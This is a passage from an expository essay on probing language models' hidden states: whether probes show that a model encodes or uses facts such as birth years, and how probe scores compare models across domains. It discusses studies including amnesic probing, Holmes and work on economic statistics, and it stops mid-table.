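$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{other}}}$$

In a version of the experiment that also included the larger Qwen3 32B, the differences in AUC for the three original models were only 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over the layers. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the difference was 0.034, or 6.8 percent of the best other model's AUC. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for the best other model and 0.53 for Gemma's own hidden states, so neither was much better than chance. At the best layers, the differences were larger, at 0.030 to 0.081.

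The choice of questions also favors a model's own hidden states. If Llama's hidden states reflect whether Llama will succeed, that signal misleads a probe predicting Gemma's success on every question where the two models disagree. Some of the gap may come from misleading signals in the other model rather than extra information in the model's own hidden states. The gap is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, since signals about the question alone would be equally useful from either model.

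This control can test a claim that Gemma has special access to its own reliability, but not a claim that it knows a particular fact. If Llama's hidden states predict Gemma's mistakes as well as Gemma's own do, the probe has not shown that Gemma has any special access. But if Llama's hidden states identify Volvo Buses as the maker of the B58, Gemma may still know it too, because both models may have learned the fact from similar text.

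## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe reads a language model's hidden states from outside the model, and the model may not use what the probe finds when it chooses its next token. Some philosophers and neuroscientists therefore apply a stricter standard, that a system encodes or represents a fact only if its own later computation uses that fact. By this standard, a regression could predict every birth year perfectly from Llama 2's hidden states and still not show that Llama 2 encodes birth years.

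### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have a method much like probing, called neural decoding or multivariate pattern analysis. They record brain activity and train a classifier to predict something from it, such as whether a person was looking at a face or a house. If the classifier succeeds, they often infer that the activity represents faces and houses. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, because what a researcher can decode is a poor guide to what the activity represents. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* raises four conceptual objections to the same kind of inference.

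For language models, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A claim that a system represents a property should help to explain what the system does.
2. A hidden state affects what the system does only through what later parts of the system read from it.
3. A probe's success shows that an outside reader can extract the property.
4. Later parts of the system need not read the hidden state as the probe does.
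5. So a probe's success does not establish that the system represents the property.

The fourth premise is easiest to accept for brains, because a classifier can combine signals from several places even when no single downstream region receives all of them. In a transformer, the later layers receive the whole hidden state and read much of it through linear maps, so a linear probe is at least a plausible imitation of them. But those layers have their own weights, and they may not use the direction the probe found.

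The first premise is partly a choice of definition. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a philosophy paper, points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without involving a cognitive system. It reserves "representation" for states whose content makes a difference to later processing, and notes that high mutual information doesn't guarantee this. Someone who uses "encoded" to mean usable information can accept this and keep the word, but they can't then explain the model's answers by information the model may not have used.

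### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the stricter view into something researchers can test. Harding splits the model at a hidden state into an upstream part, which computes the hidden state, and a downstream part, which turns it into an output. The criteria for saying that the hidden states represent a property are:

- **Information:** the hidden states carry information about the property. A successful probe shows this.
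- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform a given task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a hidden state can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding's example of the third is a BERT model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if a hidden state can represent a noun as a verb.

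*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to tying representation to one task, because the resulting claims are much less general. The second objection matters for birth years because a model might use Einstein's birth year when asked for it but not when asked about relativity.

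To test for use, a researcher reduces the information about the property in a hidden state, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the downstream part reads the property. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for it. If *g* is a probe, *H* the entropy of its predictions and *a* the intervention, then

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

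must hold for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. A probe that was 95 percent sure that a word was a noun, for example, should become less sure. Harding suggests admitting only linear probes, and only the smallest of those that do equally well, but leaves the full list of plausible stand-ins as an open problem. The stricter view therefore still depends on a choice of reader.

### Encoding what the task didn't need

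In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for the task they learn. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense was the same throughout, it couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. They made two similar selections, one in which every subject was singular and one in which every object was.

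For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs in which the property varied. They then trained a small neural-network probe to predict the property from each network's sentence vectors. The probe's test sentences used different key words from its training sentences, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing words. These are its accuracies for a network that reads sentences in both directions and averages its hidden states, where chance is 50 percent:

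| Property | GloVe start, property varied | GloVe start, property constant | Random start, property varied | Random start, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless for the task barely changed the probes' scores. Probes scored much higher on networks that began with GloVe's static word vectors than on networks that began with random ones, so most of the information about tense came from GloVe's training and not from the task. Tense had presumably helped GloVe predict which words occur together, even though it was useless for judging the sentence pairs.

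The rule used to select sentences by tense also agreed with an existing set of labels only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. Ravichander and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with strings of the letters *a* and *b*. The task was to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings, chosen at random, had a *c* inserted. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but gave lower probe scores, which suggests that larger networks have spare capacity to encode information they don't need.

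They did not compare these results with results from an untrained network, where a probe might also have detected the *c*. Detecting it there would support their conclusion, because it would mean that a network can pass on information about its input without having learned to use it.

### Removing a property step by step

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went on to test use directly. Their method removes a property from the hidden states and measures how much worse the model does. They applied it to BERT, which learns by predicting words that have been blanked out of a sentence. For part of speech, the procedure is:

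1. Collect hidden states for many words and label each with its part of speech.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. It has a weight vector *w* for each possible label.
3. Remove from every hidden state its component along each *w*.
4. Train a new classifier on what is left, and remove its directions too.
5. Stop when a new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label.
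6. Give the cleaned hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

For a single direction, the third step is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The weighted sum of the new hidden state is *w* · *h*′ = *w* · *h* − *w* · *h* = 0 for every word, so that classifier now gives every word the same output. One round rarely removes all the information, because other directions usually carry some of it.

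Removing any directions at all may damage the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equally many random ones. BERT's accuracy on hidden words was about 57 percent before any removal. The table shows what happened afterwards:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 820 | 71.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
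| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entities | 95 | 90.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The clearest contrast is between named entities and phrase boundaries. Always guessing the most common label is right 86 percent of the time for named entities and about 59 percent for phrase boundaries. A probe improves on this by only 5 points for named entities but by about 25 for phrase boundaries. Yet removing named-entity information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words by 9 points, while removing phrase-boundary information lowered it by about 1. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing phrase-boundary information raised accuracy slightly.

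The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is good too, because removing that information caused the kind of errors we would expect if it did. Removing the 12 tags lowered accuracy from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. Knowing the part of speech helps more with determiners, because there are only a few of them and thousands of nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

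The results for grammatical relations are much weaker. BERT's hidden states have only 768 coordinates, so removing 820 directions, some of which must overlap, left nothing. When BERT could see the word, the procedure removed 738 directions and accuracy fell from 94 to 7 percent. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12 percent, so nearly all of the drop was not specific to grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BERT uses this information to predict words.

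They also report no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. A correlation, or the lack of one, would be hard to interpret with only six properties and very different numbers of directions removed. The result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property at the layer tested.

### Removing too much or too little

A linear classifier will use any feature that helps it predict a property, including features that only correlate with that property. For example, a word's position in a sentence is related to its grammatical role, so removing information about the role may also remove some information about position. Similarly, most physicists in a database of notable people lived fairly recently, so a birth-year regression may rely partly on profession. If researchers removed the regression's direction and Llama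 2 could no longer give Einstein's birth year, the model might have lost information about who Einstein was.

Elazar and colleagues tried to check whether they had removed more than the intended property by restoring it. They attached a vector for the correct label to each cleaned hidden state, retrained the word-prediction layer, and measured whether accuracy recovered. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy rose to 66.5 percent, which they take as a sign that they had removed little else. However, 66.5 percent is well above the original 57 percent, because BERT was now given the hidden word's part of speech, which it previously had to work out. That extra help could hide a lot of unintended damage.

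The procedure can also remove too little. In the earlier example, where a hidden state has coordinates *a*, *b* and *ab*, a linear classifier for the product would find the third coordinate and the procedure would delete it. No linear classifier could then predict the product, but a later layer could multiply *a* by *b* again. Something similar may have happened in BERT. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible and removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Those layers had recovered most of the information, perhaps from nonlinear traces or from neighboring words.

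If performance drops after a property is removed, the cause may be something other than the loss of that property. If it doesn't drop, the model may still have the property in another form, or may have used it in an earlier layer. Removing information about where phrases end hurt performance most at BERT's sixth layer and hardly mattered at the last. Removing part of speech did the most harm around the third layer and at the twelfth, whereas probe accuracy for part of speech peaked only towards the end of the network. The layer with the best probe score may therefore be a poor place to test whether the model uses a property.

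### Neurons for space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark accept that finding maps and timelines in Llama 2 doesn't show that the model uses them. To look for evidence of use, they turned to individual neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and adds a result back into it. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these tracked places or dates quite well by themselves. One neuron in Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

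They then gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", so that the next digit would be the decade. While the model processed each prompt, they fixed this neuron at each of a range of values, and did the same with nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. For a song, a film and a book, changing that neuron alone changed the model's most likely next digit.

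In a second experiment, they set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and ran the model on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they list the ten places where the model's prediction of the next token worsened most. Setting one space neuron to zero raised the loss by 1.97 on "Europe" in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its previous value.

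The lists match the names "space neuron" and "time neuron" only loosely. For the Etna neuron, seven of the ten missing tokens were "Europe" or a word like "Southern" that probably introduced it. This fits a neuron that represents being in Europe just as well as one that represents a coordinate. All ten contexts for the other space neuron concerned climate. The neuron that had changed the decade affected part of a year in only two of its ten contexts, and most of the other contexts were titles of songs, albums or films. For the fourth neuron, none of the ten missing tokens was part of a year.

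These are only the worst cases for each neuron, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't report an average effect or the same list for an ordinary neuron. Holding a neuron at an extreme value can also produce effects that the neuron doesn't have at its normal values. The decade experiment is still better evidence of use than any probe score, because it shows that a component aligned with the probe can influence a date the model is about to write. It doesn't show that the model gets its dates from a timeline encoded at the end of a person's name. A more direct test would shift the hidden state at the name along the probe's direction and check whether the year in the model's answer changes by the expected amount.

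### Easy to decode, or prominent

A different approach is to ask how much of the hidden state a property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual regression. Their encoding probe takes a list of properties and predicts the hidden state from them. The unexplained variance, UV, is the share of the hidden state's variance that the prediction misses, which is 1 − R². To measure one property's contribution, they leave it out and fit the regression again:

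$$\text{contribution of } p = \text{UV}(\text{all properties except } p) - \text{UV}(\text{all properties})$$

A linear probe can decode a feature perfectly even if the feature explains very little of the variance in a model's activations. As an extreme case, suppose that one of the 5,120 coordinates in Llama 2 13B were exactly a person's birth year, on a suitable scale, and that the other coordinates had the same variance but were unrelated to the year. A linear probe for the year would have an R² of 1, but the year would explain only 1/5,120 of the variance in the activations, or about 0.02 percent.

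Shen and colleagues found a difference of this kind in wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech. At the best layer for each, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, averaged over the possible labels. In the encoding probe, however, speaker identity contributed less than the speech sounds did. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, the top layers contained almost nothing except speaker identity, yet an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from them more accurately than chance.

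Including several properties in one regression also helps separate correlated properties. In BERT, leaving out grammatical features made the reconstruction worse even when the regression still included static word vectors, so the grammatical information was not just a by-product of word identity.

The size of a contribution depends on how the researcher describes the property. Shen and colleagues used a static vector of 100 numbers for each word. When they compressed the vectors to 25 numbers, the contribution in wav2vec2 fell to 57 percent of its original size, and at 10 numbers it fell to 29 percent. They accept that this calls for caution when comparing properties. They also say that the method can't establish what the model uses. A later layer can give a large weight to a coordinate that hardly varies, or ignore one that varies a lot, so neither the prominence of a property nor its decodability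 establishes whether the model uses it.

### Causal tests also need a limited reader

Intervening on a model doesn't avoid the problem of choosing how to read its hidden states. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if any rearrangement of those states is allowed, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm. Their experiments also show that this choice can change a finding about where a model stores information.

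In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to judge whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those two answers agreed. One algorithm for this task works out the two equalities first. A linear rearrangement matched the network to this algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third, as if the network no longer kept the equalities there. A flexible rearrangement matched them almost perfectly in all three layers. But a flexible rearrangement also matched an untrained network to the algorithm more than 80 percent of the time, so its success in the third layer is weak evidence that the trained network kept the equalities there.

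Testing on held-out data helps here, as it does with probes. In the task about who receives something, Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible rearrangement on names absent from its training data, and the match was poor. They describe the perfect match in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting that is not guaranteed to carry over to new inputs.

They suggest restricting the rearrangement to linear functions if there is reason to believe the model stores the feature linearly. They find this intuitively appealing, because the linear match improved as the model got better at the task, but say they can't justify it formally. Even the linear rearrangement sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model gave the right answer, so the rearrangement may have learned part of the task too. A claim that a model uses birth years therefore needs a stated family of interventions and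 a test on new people, much as a claim that it encodes them needs a stated family of probes.

### Why unused information can still matter

The stricter view is right for explaining a particular answer, but less suitable for an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do with another prompt or some further training.

Ozdemir's simplest prompt was only a name. It didn't require Llama 2 to produce a year, so removing the year from the model's hidden state might have had little effect on the next token. But Gurnee and Tegmark point out that training encourages a model that processes text from left to right to represent information that later text might require. The words after "Albert Einstein" could ask about his birth or his violin, so information that the model doesn't use on this prompt may be needed on another.

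In some cases, only the availability of information matters. Shen and colleagues mention privacy, which is at risk if someone can identify a speaker from a speech model's hidden states, whether or not the model uses the speaker's identity. Ravichander and colleagues warn against using probes to explain how a model does its task, but say that probes can still show what is available to another system that builds on the hidden states. If that system is a linear layer on top of a frozen model, it is the same as a linear probe, and the held-out score directly measures how well it will do on similar data.

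Fine-tuning the whole model changes its parameters and therefore its hidden states, so a probe score from before fine-tuning can only predict performance afterward. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment gives some reason to trust that prediction, since the score of the probe on a person's name closely tracked how well the fine-tuned models answered questions about held-out people. But Elazar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tamkin and others in which probe scores did not correlate with performance after fine-tuning, and in Park's experiments with invented cities, the same map led to very different results depending on the further training. An evaluator who cares about fine-tuning can test the prediction by training the model on questions about some of the people and asking it about the rest.

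## Evaluating a domain and evaluating a task

Ozdemir's second claim in AI Office Hours was that probing evaluates a model in a whole domain instead of on a task. The post doesn't argue for this claim, but the argument would probably go like this:

1. A task score mixes what a model knows with how well it follows instructions, keeps to an answer format and writes text.
2. A probe bypasses all of that, because it reads a hidden state before the model has written anything.
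3. A sample of facts can stand for a whole domain.
4. A probe reads every model equally well.
5. So the probe scores of several models on the same sample compare their knowledge of the domain.

### Competence and performance

The first two premises apply the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms for language models without the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or can be competent and still fail an exam because of panic.

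A test can also make demands unrelated to what it is meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank, who showed language models numbered pairs of sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked for the number of the better one. Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question, and the models often did better by this measure.

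*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Models were given one worked example and then asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B nearly always chose the second number, so their accuracy was about 50 percent. Linear probes on their hidden states identified the larger number 98 percent of the time for Llama and 96 percent for Mistral.

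Like probing, comparing the probabilities a model gives to strings of text avoids instructions and answer formats. For Einstein, an evaluator could compare the probabilities of 1879 and other years after the words "Albert Einstein was born in", without labeled people or a regression. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that these probabilities reflect a model's competence, while its answers to prompts reflect its performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) instead treats probes as the measure of competence. To justify the extra work of probing, an evaluator needs evidence that hidden states reveal something the probabilities don't.

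There is some evidence of this for grammar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 ordinary English sentences, corrupted a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the corrupted copies. They tested the probe on sentences that people had compiled to test grammar. It did better than the models' probabilities in English and in most comparisons in six other languages. On Swedish sentences, for example, the probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the probabilities. The main exception was a Dutch test with pairs of nearly identical sentences, where comparing probabilities identified the grammatical one more often than the probe did.

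Wang and colleagues also tried the probe on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was implausible, and it did worse than the probabilities, as a test of grammar should. Psychologists look for both kinds of result when they judge whether a test measures what it claims to. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies these ideas to benchmarks for language models, a test's scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar things and not with scores on tests of different things.

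A probe bypasses instructions and answer formats, but its score still measures a kind of performance, by the model and the regression together. A competent model can fail if a weighted sum of its activations can't recover the information, and a less competent one can pass because the regression was trained on labels.

### Why an error of 80 years can still be informative

Ozdemir concedes that none of the 15 models tested yields a good predictor of birth and death years, but says that this isn't the point. That is reasonable, because the database already contains those years. The regression is meant to compare the models, and it can do that well even if each individual prediction is poor.

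Suppose two models have R² scores of 0.50 and 0.45 on the same 10,000 held-out people. With a standard deviation of 113 years, their probes miss by 80 and 84 years. Neither would be any use to a biographer. But if the data roughly follow bell curves, the standard error of R² is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{4R^2(1-R^2)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.5 \times 0.25}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.007$$

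so the difference of 0.05 is very unlikely to be luck. Large errors can even help, because a test that every model passes with nearly full marks can't rank them. What matters is why one model scores higher than another, which could be for reasons other than knowledge.

### Holmes and the grammar of 59 models

Linguists had used probes to measure competence before Ozdemir's post, but their studies usually examined only a few models and properties. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 274 such studies, which together covered 289 tasks and 161 models. Only one task, part-of-speech tagging, had results for more than a fifth of the models.

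*Holmes* is a benchmark of 208 datasets on 66 features of English, in five groups: morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. For each dataset, Waldis and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of a frozen model, using five random seeds. The scores varied little between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.02. In control tasks with random labels, the probes scored much lower than on the real labels, by 0.31 on average. But the researchers ran these controls only on models with up to 200 million parameters. Larger models usually have longer hidden states, which make it easier for a probe to learn arbitrary labels.

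No model was best at everything. The models did better on morphology and syntax than on the other three groups, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Instruction tuning raised models' win rate against other models by an average of 10 points in morphology and 5 in syntax, but lowered it by 3 in semantics. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, by contrast, found that instruction tuning did not significantly change competence.

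Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders such as BERT, which process text in both directions, won 52 percent of their comparisons, while decoders such as GPT-2, which process it from left to right, won 21 percent. Llama 2 70B is hundreds of times larger than BERT but was worse than BERT at identifying the parts of speech of the 20 most common words.

Llama 2 70B is unlikely to know less about English grammar than BERT. Waldis and colleagues suggest that its lower probing score comes from the missing context to the right of each word. An evaluator could test this by putting each sentence in the prompt twice and probing the second copy, since by then a decoder has processed the whole sentence. Until someone does so, the gap between encoders and decoders could reflect the position being probed as much as what the models know.

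Waldis and colleagues also compared their rankings with prompt-based rankings on a grammar test that both covered, and found a rank correlation of only 0.05. They conclude that prompting is no substitute for probing. But most of the prompted scores were below chance, so the prompts probably measured very little about grammar, and the comparison can't confirm that the probes measured it well.

### Counties, districts and companies

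Regional economics seems better suited to linear regression, because many of its facts are numbers. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) wanted to know whether language models could help fill gaps in economic data. In *Revealing economic facts*, they compared probes with the models' text answers for 3,142 US counties, 1,986 US companies, and regions of the UK, Germany and the European Union.

The prompt was the beginning of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and the text answer was the number the model wrote next. For the probe, Buckmann and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, taken from the 25th layer of Llama 3 8B. They never put counties from the same state in both the training and test data, so the probe could not just learn each state's average.

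They scored both methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method puts the counties in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the truth. These are some of the results:

| Statistic | Probe | Text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
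| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people, German districts | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Total assets, US companies | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Ratio of costs to revenue, US companies | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Ratio of share price to book value, US companies | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The probe's advantage was largest for less common statistics. In a comparison of four models on the counties and companies, its average lead was 16 points of rank correlation for the two largest, Llama 3 8B and 70B. The text answers did slightly better than the probe on the populations of US counties and UK districts, but not of European regions. For every statistic that could be tested except population, the probe also did better within most individual states.

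Rank correlation probably understates how good the text answers on population were. For many counties, especially large ones, Llama 3 8B wrote the exact figure, while the probe's estimates were only close. A measure that counted exact matches would have strongly favored the text answers. For the other statistics that Buckmann and colleagues plotted, the text answers clustered on a few values, so they couldn't be used to rank counties that shared a value. It might be fairer to compare the probe with the average of all the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, because this average could differ between two counties even if the most probable answer was the same.

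Letting a model reason before answering did not consistently improve its answers. On samples of 500 counties or companies, Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, with the general model it was based on. The reasoning model wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the general model. It did much better on the three county statistics that were hardest for the general model, but a probe on the general model beat both models' answers on most statistics.

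### What the labels contribute

Predicting birth years from hidden states is itself a supervised task, despite the contrast between probes and tasks in the argument for domain evaluation. In the comparison above, the regression learned from thousands of true values, while the language model received none.

This advantage matters less than it might seem, because a regression trained on only 50 examples still beat the text answers on nearly every statistic. When Buckmann and colleagues put five examples in the prompt, it worked less well on average than the plain unfinished sentence. In the number comparisons, however, labels made a big difference. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on the task, the average accuracy of the models' written answers rose from 57 to 92 percent, close to the probes' average of 96 percent. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the improved answers don't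 prove that the original model had the knowledge, but they show that comparing a trained probe with the answers of a model that wasn't trained on the task can be misleading.

Labels can also change what a probe measures. Suppose a model has never seen figures on overdue mortgages, but its hidden states reflect how poor each county is. The regression can learn from its labels that poorer counties have more overdue mortgages, and then predict the figures fairly well. Buckmann and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that a model may have a "generalised economic understanding" of counties even if it never saw a particular figure.

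One of their tests supports this for companies. When they replaced the unfinished sentence with a prompt that only named the company, the probe did equally well on most statistics. Since that prompt contained no question, the hidden state evidently didn't need to contain the answer to a particular one. For regions, however, naming the statistic helped.

They also trained a neural network on all but one of the statistics in a dataset and used it to predict the remaining one. Its predictions were usually worse than the text answers, so the hidden states do not seem to encode the requested statistic in one consistent form that a single probe could read. But when they added the model's text answers for the missing statistic to the training data, as rough substitutes for the true values, the network beat those answers by an average of 7.2 points. This is good evidence that the probes' success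 doesn't depend entirely on true values for the statistic being predicted.

Indirect evidence makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned a particular figure, but it may be an advantage when evaluating a domain. If a regression on overdue mortgages draws on everything the hidden state contains about a county's wealth, housing and jobs, its score reflects more of the domain than that one statistic. This is probably the best argument for Ozdemir's claim. However, the score doesn't show which of these things the model knows, or how much of the connection between them came from the regression.

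### One target is not a domain

A set of birth years samples different people but only one kind of fact about them. Biography also covers what people did, whom they knew and why they are remembered, and a model could be good at dates and bad at all of these.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes educational testing's standard way to examine this problem, which is to treat the use of a test as a chain of inferences that each need their own evidence. In Ozdemir's case, the chain runs from the regression's predictions to an R², from the sampled people to other notable people, from birth years to biography as a whole, and then to a decision about which model to use. Results on held-out people can support the inference to other people in the same database, but not the inference from birth years to biography.

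*Revealing economic facts* shows how much the choice of target matters. For US companies, the probe's rank correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.93 across nine statistics, with an average of 0.62. An evaluator who tested only total assets would conclude that Llama 3 8B knows American companies extremely well, while one who tested only the ratio of share price to book value would conclude the opposite. The average also depends on which statistics are included. Total assets and market value both reflect company size, so including both gives size extra weight.

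Different targets can also change the order of the models. In *Holmes*, the average correlation between the rankings for any two of the five groups was 0.547 by Kendall's tau, a measure based on pairs. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order is

$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.547}{2} \approx 0.77$$

Nearly a quarter of the pairs therefore changed places between, say, syntax and semantics, although both are part of the same language.

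Linear regression also works best for numerical facts. History includes many dates, but much of it concerns causes, alliances and motives, which have no natural scale. A classifier can cover more. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, trains a linear probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which would work for any fact that an evaluator can turn into a question. However, the evaluator then has to write questions and wrong answers, as for an ordinary test.

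### Reading 15 models in the same way

Ozdemir compared 15 models by their R² for birth years, averaged over the middle and final layers. The BERT models scored lowest. A multilingual BERT beat a larger English one, and Mistral 7B v0.2 matched the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Ozdemir concludes from the multilingual BERT result that training data matters, and from the Mistral result that size isn't everything. Both conclusions may well be true, but the results support them only if the probe was equally good at extracting what each model encodes.

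One difference is the length of the hidden states. BERT's base version has 768 coordinates and Llama 2 13B has 5,120, so a regression has far more weights to fit for Llama. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both models would reach an R² of 0.60 if the regression had unlimited training data. With *n* people, *d* coordinates and no ridge penalty, the expected held-out score is roughly

$$R^2_{\text{held-out}} \approx 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-1}$$

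where the R² on the right is the score with unlimited data. The two models would then appear to differ as follows:

| People in the training data | Score reported | 768 coordinates | 5,120 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | On the training data | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 10,240 | On held-out people | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | On the training data | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | On held-out people | 0.60 | 0.58 |

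With 10,240 people, the longer hidden state looks much better on the training data and much worse on held-out people, although the two hidden states are equally informative. A ridge penalty or more people would reduce the difference. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing representations of the same size where possible, because a shorter one may reach its best score with a simpler probe and so look better. It also recommends comparing trends over a range of probes instead of relying on a single score.

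Compressing every hidden state to the same length is one remedy, but the results then depend on the length chosen. For income per person in US counties, the rank correlation in *Revealing economic facts* was 0.73 with all 4,096 coordinates, 0.68 with 25 principal components and 0.40 with 200. The extra components presumably let the regression fit patterns that didn't hold in other US states.

The best layer also differs between models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) probed models for whether an answer was correct, and the best layer was the final one for the GPT-2 models but 46 to 75 percent of the way through for larger models. Averaging the middle and final layers, as Ozdemir did, could therefore lower some models' scores more than others'. *LUMOS* avoids this by choosing the best layer for each model on separate development data.

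An evaluator can probe all models in the same way or probe each in the way that suits it best. Buckmann and colleagues did some of both. They probed the last layer of each model so that they could compare models with different numbers of layers, but they compressed the hidden states of Phi-3, a Microsoft model, because it generally scored higher that way. Using the best method for each model seems fairer when the question is what models know, provided that the evaluator searches equally hard for all of them and does not use the test data to choose. Identical treatment makes more sense when the question is which hidden states are easiest to use without any tuning.

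The AI Office Hours post does not say whether every model was tried with the longer prompt that helped Llama 2 13B. If only some were, the ranking partly reflects the prompts.

### The same error, a different R²

The spread of the sample does not affect a ranking of models on the same people, because every model's score has the same denominator. It matters a great deal when an evaluator compares scores from different samples or different domains. An error of 80 years gives these scores:

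| Standard deviation of the birth years | R² with an error of 80 years |
|---|---|
| 80 years | 0.00 |
| 113 years | 0.50 |
| 300 years | 0.93 |
| 450 years | 0.97 |

A model could therefore appear to know ancient and modern history together much better than modern history alone, just because the first sample covers more centuries. In practice the error would probably change too, since models may know less about obscure ancient figures, but we can't separate the two effects using R² alone. Comparing domains is even harder. An R² of 0.6 for birth years and 0.7 for unemployment rates would not show that a model knows more about economics than about history, because the scores depend on how varied each sample is and how much of that variation is easy to predict.

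### Parameters per unit of R²

After ranking the models, Ozdemir divides the number of parameters by R² to measure how efficiently three of them store information. By this measure, BERT is more efficient than Llama 2 7B and 13B, which Ozdemir attributes to BERT's architecture and training.

The calculation almost guarantees this result. R² can't exceed 1, but there is no such limit on the number of parameters. These four models are invented:

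| Invented model | Parameters | R² | Parameters per unit of R² |
|---|---|---|---|
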